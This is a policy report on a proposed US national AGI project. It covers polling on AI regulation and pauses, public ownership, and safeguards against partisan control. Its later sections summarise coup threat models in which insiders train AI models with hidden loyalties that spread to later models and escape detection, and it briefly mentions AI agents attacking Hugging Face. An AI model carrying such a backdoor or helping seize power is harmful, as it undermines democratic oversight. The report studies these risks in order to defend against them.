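The groups disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Trump wants America to build it first, while Sanders wants to ban it and imprison people who build it. Compromising on the budget would not help, since even a smaller superintelligence project would be illegal under the ban. People who think a few months' lead could decide a war would find a pause of unknown length just as unacceptable.

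The companies' role is nearly as hard to settle. The China hawks need the companies as willing contractors, but the companies would be unlikely to cooperate if the same law took half their shares. A smaller public stake might be possible, but Sacks and his allies would resist it and Sanders would think it too small.

Diplomacy leaves more room for compromise. Trump has denounced a "globalist scheme" to control AI, but he discussed AI with Xi Jinping in September. According to iDNES.cz, they agreed that safety measures were necessary. A project could go ahead while the United States and China negotiated the inspections Khanna wants. But Sanders wants an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, which the United States could not sign while keeping a project meant to build it.

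Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids some of this by postponing the decision. People who want to race to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it could both vote for seven years of testing, each expecting the results to support their position. But if the tests suggested that superintelligence was close, the energy secretary would send Congress a list of options that might include nationalisation. The bill's supporters would then have to decide whether the government should build superintelligence or prevent it from being built.

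## What does the public want, and does understanding the risks build support?

Most Americans want the government to make AI companies follow safety rules, but most also doubt that it will regulate AI well. No published survey seems to have asked them whether the government should build AGI itself. Explaining the dangers might not build support for a national project, because many of the people who worry most about AI would rather slow or stop it.

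### Support for safety rules

Voters prefer mandatory AI safety rules to both no regulation and a temporary ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, mostly by asking them to choose between two policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, with support from 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans. They also preferred the standards to a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, by 66 percent to 21.

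The institute favours regulation, and its wording probably raised the support it measured. It described standards that would prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control, which few people would oppose. But it asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support never fell below 59 percent.

Other pollsters got similar answers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll, published in October, in which about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared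 with half of Republicans.

The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties negligible, which is true of its main questions but not of these two. Asking whether the government has done too little invites people to judge Trump, a Republican president who has made fast development his own cause, in a way that asking what the rules should be does not. A pollster could therefore show agreement between the parties by asking about future safety rules, or a split by asking about the government's record.

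The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed voters in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. *July 21, 2026* (Opinion Today, 2026) reports that large majorities of both parties agreed on proposals to regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes what is probably the same survey, in which voters overwhelmingly wanted a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test. The program usually briefs people on each proposal and shows them arguments from both sides before they answer, so its results are a better guide than most polls to what people think after hearing the objections.

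### Doubts about the government

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a February survey in which 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Since 2024, when Biden was president, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government had fallen from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats had risen from 54 to 74 percent.

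Much of this trust seems to depend on who is president. If a national AGI project started under Trump, three-quarters of Democrats would doubt the government's competence from the outset. If a Democrat then won in 2028, many Republicans would probably start to doubt it instead.

CBS News (2026) found similar doubts in a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May. Two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents took this view, while Republicans were divided.

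Many people would nevertheless give the government more power over AI. *Yapay zekada telif ve hak tartışması* (2026), from the Turkish newspaper Takvim, lists some results of a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults taken on 18 and 19 June. In the poll, 81 percent would let the federal government block the release of an AI system it found risky. But only 49 percent thought the government rather than the companies should have the final say on safety standards, and only 30 percent trusted it more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe.

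A person can want someone to be able to stop a dangerous product without thinking the government is a good judge of AI. Supporting a national project would take more trust, because the government would build the most dangerous models as well as decide whether they were safe.

### Owning the companies

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports that 69 percent of respondents to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund, as Senator Sanders's bill would do. But a CNBC poll from about the same time, which Opinion Today summarises, found that only 19 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies, while 49 percent said it was not appropriate and 32 percent were undecided.

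If both samples represent the public fairly well, some people must hold both views, since 69 percent and 49 percent add up to 118. The overlap would be at least 18 percent of the public. (This is rough, because Verasight surveyed adults and CNBC surveyed voters.)

Verasight asked about a fund that would share the profits of a few very rich companies that many people expect to take their jobs. CNBC asked about American companies in general, at a time when the Trump administration was buying stakes in some of them. A Democrat who dislikes those purchases could easily say no to CNBC and yes to Verasight. A Republican might answer the same way because he sees the fund as compensation and the government's stakes as meddling.

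Another poll suggests that people want a share of the money companies make more than they want the government to run them. The Republican polling firm Cygnal concluded in *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* that voters drawn to the word "socialism" were thinking about health care, housing and corporate power, and were "not asking for government ownership of the economy". This would explain why so many support Sanders's fund, which would own half of each company but leave its managers in charge.

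InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that 64 percent of people still favoured the fund when Verasight told them that Sanders backed it. But neither The Next Web nor InvestmentNews mentions a version of the question that included the objections an opponent's advertisements would raise, such as the risk that investors would take their money abroad.

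### Who should run advanced AI

A RAND survey comes closest to asking about a national project. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. Respondents could also say that no oversight was necessary, or choose "none of the above".

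"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose an institution, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that a person trusts nobody on the list, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. Distrust would be much worse news for anyone planning a project.

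The result is fairly encouraging for the public-private partnership the Harrises recommend, and less so for a project the government runs alone. But the question left out what the partnership would do or cost, and whether it would build anything new.

A few other surveys touch on parts of the idea:

- A poll of Democratic voters in September 2026 asked about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. Its sponsor writes in Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) that far more of them supported this for AI than opposed it. He claims a majority for railroads but not for AI, so many were presumably undecided.
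- In an undated American survey by the research firm Public First, more people thought that increasing government funding for AI research was a bad idea than a good one. They said the same about banning new research.
- Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that voters are deeply sceptical of multibillion-dollar federal contracts for AI, which is how the China commission wanted to pay for its programme.
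- In 2018, when the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest, university researchers and the US military came top, each with the confidence of about half.

The military's result is some evidence against Chessen and Martell, who expect a military project to add to suspicion. But the result is eight years old, and few respondents had ever talked to a chatbot.

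The Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research is more definite. Its March 2026 presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, states that the public does not want the government "to run the industry". This may well be right, but none of the questions in the presentation asked voters about it. Presenting it as a finding is the same mistake as citing the 78 percent who want safety standards as evidence of support for a Manhattan Project.

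### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of the problems with ordinary polls by using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages of policies and researchers work out which features affected the choice. The survey ran in December 2025 with 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, 2,012 were American.

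Each person saw pairs of invented plans for regulating AI and picked the better one. The eight possible plans prioritized either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg combined these features at random, so they could calculate how often people chose a plan with a given feature, whatever else was in it. If nobody cared about a feature, people would choose plans with it half the time.

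Whether a plan put safety or innovation first had by far the largest effect on which plans Americans preferred. Plans that put safety first won about 56 percent of the time, and plans that put innovation first won about 44 percent. Government control beat company control by only about 3 points. International regulation beat national regulation by a similar margin, but Americans had no clear preference between the two.

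Political leaning made no difference to these choices, which is encouraging for a bipartisan policy. But in the experiment, government control meant control over regulation, not the government building anything, and none of the plans offered a ban.

Richer and better educated people in professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than everyone else, and more about having the government in charge. They might therefore support a national project more readily than the public would.

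### The September polls on stopping AI

In September 2026, shortly after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, several polls asked about stopping or slowing AI. Supporters of a ban most often quote the 68 percent support found by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports support among 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans. Sanders and Casar had not yet introduced the bill, so people were responding to a short description of it.

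Public First, polling for Politico, asked about a pause and got a much lower figure. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48 percent of Americans wanted one and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly split, 44 percent to 40, while Kamala Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 percent to 28. The Ukrainian news site IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that respondents could agree either that AI was already advanced enough and further work should pause, or that developers should carry on because more powerful models would greatly benefit humanity.

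A Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked about slowing down instead. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options about pace.

| Pollster | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
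| Public First | 2,064 adults | Pause work on more powerful AI, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Support for stopping falls when people can choose something milder. Quinnipiac's 30 percent is probably the best estimate of how many Americans prefer a halt to the alternatives, while the 68 percent is the share who would accept one if a politician offered it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

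The AI Policy Institute had found the same effect in June. 63 percent of respondents chose a ban on more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent did when they could choose mandatory standards instead.

### Would understanding the risks help?

Some people who want a large government programme think it needs an informed public. Chessen and Martell argue in Lawfare that people trust a technology when they understand its risks and benefits, know how to reduce the risks, and believe the benefits outweigh the risks. A supporter of a national project could similarly argue that voters will not pay $244 billion a year, or let the president take the country's AI chips, unless they know what the danger is.

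Chessen and Martell ask for the public to understand the danger and know how to reduce it, but nobody knows how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. A voter who fully understood this might reasonably conclude that the government should stop the work.

To support a project instead, the voter would have to believe that somebody will build AGI anyway. Many Americans already expect this. In a survey by Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute (2025), very few adults thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist. But nearly three-quarters wanted developers to go slowly under heavy regulation, so expecting AGI had not made them want to hurry. The voter would also have to believe that the government would build it more safely than the companies, and Verasight's 30 percent suggests that most people don't yet believe this.

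People who are more worried about AI tend to want more restraint. Lundgren and Tallberg found that those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety over innovation. In the Annenberg survey, 83 percent of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had regulated it too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive one. Both studies compare people who already held different views of AI, so they cannot show that teaching people about the risks would change their minds.

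Learning about AI in general does not seem to increase trust either. Gallup (2026) surveyed 3,152 adults in June and found that people used AI more and said they knew more about it, but their trust in it was low and had hardly changed. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Supporters of a government project could promise that it would follow this rule and claim that companies in a race never will. The promise would be popular, but it would commit the project to stopping if its researchers could not show that they control the AI.

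The kind of harm people fear also matters. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves. People who mainly fear misuse will want to know who would direct a national project, and learning more about how powerful the AI could become would make that question more urgent to them.

### Messages about China and jobs

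Supporters could talk about China instead. An undated survey by America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling group, asked people about AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. At first, 19 percent wanted policies that allowed rapid development and 66 percent wanted limits. Afterwards, 33 percent wanted the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible, but 50 percent still wanted limits.

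That is a large change for a single message, but it may overstate the effect. Everyone heard about China and then got the same question again, which strongly hinted at the expected answer. A proper experiment would have given the message to a random half of the sample. Even with that hint, the China message did not produce a majority for speed.

The RAND survey gives a better idea of who might support a government project. Sargent and colleagues compared people's choice of institution with their other answers, adjusting for age, income and sex. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a scale from 0 to 10, was linked to about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" and about 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms. Concern about Chinese leadership is therefore linked to support for companies nearly as strongly as to support for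 the government.

Each extra point in how important people thought it was to monitor powerful AI raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent and the US government by about 12 percent. So fear of China and concern about safety can both lead someone to support a government project, but people who care about safety are more likely to want other countries involved. This fits Belfield's allied project better than Aschenbrenner's.

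Most Americans want the US to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that just 15 percent were confident the US would have the most advanced AI in ten years. A politician might use that pessimism to build support for a national project, as Kennedy used Gagarin's flight to build support for the Moon program. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people which was more important, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead. Trump's voters are more willing to take the risk, and nearly half of them told Public First that the US must not fall behind even if keeping its lead is dangerous.

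Worries about jobs are a stronger message than China, at least for Democrats. Blue Rose asked 6,594 people in March what the government's priority should be. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited companies' profits, got 58 percent, and incentives to outcompete the rest of the world got 20 percent. Trump's voters also preferred helping workers, by 50 percent to 24.

Blue Rose has also tested more than 1,000 political videos in experiments since January 2025, and found that populist messages about AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In one example, the narrator claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, health care and housing. This does little to help people understand the risks. Because the videos raise support for one party, a campaign like this would make it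 harder to get the other party to support a national project.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether understanding the risks of superintelligence builds support for a government project. Researchers could explain those risks to a random half of a large sample, then ask everyone to choose between a government project, regulated companies and a ban, with the cost of each stated. For now, the indirect evidence favours the view that fear leads people to demand restraint.

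### How stable these opinions are

People will answer survey questions about things they have never thought about. In 1978 George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Superintelligence is a more familiar subject, but 44 percent of Americans in Public First's undated survey had not known that leading laboratories were trying to build it.

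Public caution about AI seems stable. In September 2023, 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. That is close to the 68 percent Data for Progress found three years later, though the questions differed. The share of respondents who expected AI to do them more harm than good changed little between Quinnipiac's March and September 2026 polls, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between.

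Opinions about what to do are much less firm. Support for banning more powerful AI fell by two-thirds when the AI Policy Institute changed the alternative it offered respondents, and the parties switched positions on trusting the government within two years. Polls also differ on which generation is more worried. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. But the Associated Press poll found more concern about the speed of development among people under 30 than among those over 60.

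A national AGI project would be even less familiar to the public than a ban, so the results of the first poll about it will probably depend heavily on whether the question mentions China, safety, Trump or the cost. Support for the moon landing also depended on the wording, and was higher when pollsters left out the cost.

### What fear did in 2026

Public fear had some effect on politicians before the summer. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump was considering a government review of models before release, and that Florida Governor Ron DeSantis was supporting a bill to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. Both were responding to growing concern. But the review Trump adopted in June was voluntary, while 65 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey that month wanted a compulsory one.

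Trump could ignore them without much political risk because few people vote based on AI. Early in 2026, Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, even though it had risen faster than any other.

Insiders' fears got a quicker response. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed within a month. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to these events, because the July attack had already put pressure on everyone.

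Insiders did not create the public's wish for restraint. Data for Progress published its 68 percent figure the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before he spoke. But executives can act on their fears without winning an election, and they found the promises they made in September acceptable. Neither they nor the public asked the government to take over the work.

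The public may have more influence over data centres than over AI models. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. A national project would need several gigawatts of data centres, and local officials could delay them even if Congress paid for the whole project. Safety rules might reduce local opposition too. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a local ban fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the data centre came with safeguards and help for workers, and 47 percent were then willing to have it built.

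## How could the project be kept from serving one party or one president?

A Democrat who votes for a national AGI project in 2027 would put it under Donald Trump's command, and a Republican who votes for it would have to accept that a Democrat might command it from January 2029. Congress can write rules to make this less alarming, but since June 2026 it probably can no longer use the most familiar one, a ban on the president firing the people in charge. It can still require a president to get others' agreement before the project trains a dangerous model, and make it likely that the other party finds out if he doesn't.

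The parties take turns commanding the army and the FBI, and the loser accepts this partly because it expects to win again. With control of AI far more capable than people, one side might be able to keep the other from ever winning again. A promise to hand the project over after an election is therefore worth little unless someone else can enforce it.

### How AGI could let a small group keep power

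In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Stable democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning could make human cooperation unnecessary.

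The most direct way for a president to use the project to seize power would be to replace people with AI systems that obey only him. He would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. He might not have to hide what he was doing either. A president is commander-in-chief, so it would sound reasonable to ask that military robots follow his orders. In a rush to deploy them, the government might not decide what the robots should do if his orders broke the law.

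An insider could also train the project's models to be secretly loyal to him. At present this would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Once AI does most of the research, the head of the project could tell it to make new models loyal to him, and each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. Outsiders might not be able to detect this if only the project had AI good enough to find it. Even if the armed forces never used the models, a few people with exclusive access could use them to break into military systems or plan a takeover that looked legal.

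Forethought gives the example of a US government project that starts in 2030. Its appointed head, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. Tighter presidential control over the project might have stopped Reeves, but it would also make it easier for a president to do the same.

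Forethought recommends avoiding a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner favours one because he thinks the constitutional checks on the armed forces are the only checks with a proven record. He notes that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that the country relies on those checks to prevent this rather than giving companies their own nuclear weapons.

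The Harrises also want a government project, but they disagree with Aschenbrenner about whether existing checks would restrain it. "Traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this," they write in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They have the better argument, because an army of obedient machines would have no generals to refuse illegal orders. The checks Aschenbrenner relies on would work well while the project still depended on thousands of people who could refuse or resign, so any new safeguards would have to be in place before it stopped depending on them.

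Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking over, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone and might never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. It adds that everyone has reason to accept strong limits while nobody knows who will hold the power. That last argument is weaker for a project starting in 2027, because everyone would know that Trump would command it for its first two years.

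### Putting the limits in law

A founding statute could set out the project's purpose, who commands it, and which uses are prohibited, such as running election campaigns or spying on political opponents. A president could not cancel the statute on his first day, the way Trump cancelled Biden's AI order. But he would still carry it out, and he could read its limits narrowly or ignore them in secret.

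Congress might be unable to take the project away from a president who wanted to keep it, because he could veto a repeal and just over a third of either chamber could sustain the veto. Congress could avoid this by making the project's authority expire every two years, so that the president would need a majority of both chambers to renew it. The Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time.

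An expiry date has its own problems. A well-run project could lapse because of an unrelated quarrel, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. A president who already had a powerful model would still have it after the law expired, so the statute would need to specify who guards the weights from then on and forbid anyone to use them.

### A board the president can fire

Congress has often tried to keep an agency out of one party's hands by putting a board in charge, limiting how many members can come from one party, and letting the president fire them only for misconduct or neglect. It gave the atomic energy commissioners this protection from firing in 1946. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, Congress probably could not give members of an AGI board the same protection.

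The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, the grounds the law required for removal. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the commission's members from being fired without such grounds.

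The Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it on his behalf must answer to him, and he must be able to fire them. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive work. A board that approved or stopped a federal project's training runs would almost certainly be doing executive work too.

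On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold removal protections for Federal Reserve governors. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) explains that Roberts based this on the Founders' belief that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. An AGI board has no such history to appeal to. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes the ruling as narrow because the administration had not let the governor argue her case when Trump fired her.

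Congress could still reserve seats for both parties, but a president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Trump has fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The decision also makes it risky to give the board strong powers. When the Court finds that a limit on dismissal is unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the agency's powers alone. Democrats might agree to a strong board because Trump could not dismiss its members, and then see a court put it under his control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the decision, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. To prevent this, the statute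 could end the board's power to approve training runs if its members lose their protection, which would leave nobody able to approve one.

### Voting rules that survive a dismissal

It is safer to assume that the president can fire any board member, and to design the board so that doing so gains the president nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority for the board to act. On a board split almost evenly between the parties, a supermajority needs at least one vote from the minority party.

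Suppose the board has seven seats, no more than four of them for one party, and needs five votes to approve a training run. If the president fired the three members from outside his party, the other four could not approve any runs until the Senate confirmed replacements. This works only if the law requires five votes. If it required two-thirds of the members present, the remaining four could approve any run the president wanted.

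A president might get around the rule by nominating people who belonged to the other party only on paper, though the Senate could reject them. He might also argue in court that the rule interferes with his command of the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies make decisions, but a rule that let the opposition block a defence project would be a harder case. The opposition could also abuse the rule, for instance by withholding its vote until it won an unrelated concession.

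Congress could more easily protect people who only inspect the project than people who direct it. The opinion distinguishes executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its work. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the Court as accepting that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it, as long as it does not impose them on the president.

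The *Slaughter* ruling affects the most detailed plan for a board, which Hastings-Woodhouse published nine months earlier. One of her models was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members can include no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must let this board into its nuclear weapons facilities and reply to its recommendations, but it does not have to follow them. She wanted the AGI board's decisions to be binding. Congress may now have to choose between a board with binding powers whose members the president can fire and an independent board that can only advise, or set up one of each.

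### What the 2025 design adds

Hastings-Woodhouse asks a project's leaders to keep assessing whether anyone can control AI more capable than people, to stay willing to give up the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Several of the seven safety features in her design would help an opposition party trust the project, though she did not choose them for that reason.

She would have one team manage the risks and another estimate them, so that the people who want to continue do not also decide how dangerous the work is. An intelligence office separate from the builders would track China's progress, because the builders could exaggerate it to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate reports about German and Soviet progress had made them less careful.

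Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel anonymously, through a representative. The proposal is modeled on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where the panel ideally comes from outside the employee's chain of command. The project would also have a plan for responding to an attempted coup by its own members, which might include shutting systems down or calling in the army.

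Her board would judge whether a model was safe to train or use inside the project, but not what the president did with the finished model. She leaves the general problem of concentrated power for others to solve, so a project could follow her whole design and still help one party stay in office.

### Congress, inspectors and judges

Congress could set up one committee for the project with equal numbers from each party, an updated version of the joint committee that oversaw atomic energy. A tied vote would block a demand for documents, so the law could let either party's members demand them without the other party's votes. A 1928 law already lets any seven members of the main House oversight committee request information from agencies, but administrations have resisted such requests, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the members can enforce them.

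The committee would depend on the executive branch for information, and an agency may not like what the committee is looking for. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. Committee staff would also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants. The statute could set a deadline for clearing a fixed number of experts chosen by each party.

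An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates waste and misconduct, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue, because ordinary inspectors know too little about AI. But presidents can fire inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

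The Government Accountability Office would be harder for a president to control, because it works for Congress and the president cannot fire its head. It could inspect the project and report to both parties, but it would have to hire many more AI specialists and could not order anyone to stop.

Federal judges are even harder to remove, since they serve for life. Congress could require the project to get a judge's approval before using its AI to watch Americans, as a special court approves the surveillance of suspected foreign agents. That court usually hears only the government's side, in secret, which makes it easy to mislead. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to watch a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges would also be poor at deciding whether a model was safe, and people can't sue over a decision they don't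 know about.

### Several laboratories, and published rules of obedience

Forethought wants the government to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company's models had a secret loyalty, the other companies' models would not share it and could help to find it. Within a national project, this would mean keeping two or more teams with separate staff, computers and models.

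Separate teams would protect better against someone like Reeves than against a president, who would command all of them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard a government can press a single supplier, and it could do the same to three. The teams could check each other only if their models were about equally good. If one model were far better, the others might not find what it had hidden.

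The project could also publish rules for how its models behave and whom they obey. Forethought proposes that models follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems. Military systems would refuse an order to join a coup even if their commander insisted it was legal. Forethought would also forbid the use of government AI to serve partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

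The rules would be hardest to apply in the situations they were written for. If two officials claimed to be president after a disputed election, a model told to obey the lawful president would have to decide which one that was. It might be safer to have military systems refuse new orders against anyone inside the country until a court ruled, but this could be disastrous if a real attack came at the same time. Many officers would hate a weapon that could refuse their orders, and the Pentagon has already treated that possibility as a security risk in its dispute with Anthropic.

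Publishing a rule also does not prove that a model follows it. To check, inspectors would have to examine the training data and code and try to make the model misbehave. Forethought recommends that several independent groups do this and that no senior executive be able to bypass the security around the models.

### A share of the profits

If the project made money, a public fund could pay everyone an equal share. Both parties' voters would then gain no matter who was president, and a president would find it harder to reward his own supporters. Polls suggest that people like the idea.

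A president might still take the credit, as Trump did in 2020 when his name appeared on relief cheques. Politicians can also reduce the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A fixed formula in the statute would help, but a later Congress could change it.

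If the fund owned shares in the laboratories, someone would have to vote them. Senator Sanders's bill gives this job to a bipartisan commission. After *Slaughter*, a president might be able to fire its members and control half the votes at every large AI company. Non-voting shares would avoid this, but the public would have no say in what the companies did.

### What can stay secret

The project would have to keep its weights and training methods classified, along with weaknesses in its security, intelligence about rivals, and any test result that explained how to make a weapon. The public can decide whether it wants the project without these details, but it does need to know that the project exists, what it costs, what it is trying to build, and who can order the models to do what.

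Here is one way to divide the information.

| Information | Public | Congressional committee | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, budget and chain of command | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Rules on whom the models obey | All of it | All of it | All of it, and they test whether models comply |
| Board votes, pauses and staff objections | Totals, after a delay | Full record | Full record |
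| Safety tests | A summary | Full results | Full results, and they can repeat the tests |
| Intelligence on rivals | A general assessment | Full briefings | What they need for their work |
| Weights and training methods | Nothing | Nothing, except in an investigation | Access on site only |

Publishing a censored version of secret findings has some precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Department must send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, without the parts that would harm national security. But the administration decides what to remove, and it could remove whatever was embarrassing. The committee could have the right to see both versions and to object publicly if it finds the cuts misleading.

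Inspectors would also have to know that the project was not training an undeclared model. Belfield describes a method for company data centres that could work here. An auditor sends a coded question to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. Inspectors from both parties could compare the busy chips with the declared training runs to look for a hidden one without seeing any secrets.

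This would not reveal a secret loyalty trained into a model during a declared run. It also would not show that the army was using the same model that the inspectors had tested. To address the second problem, the project could give the committee a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

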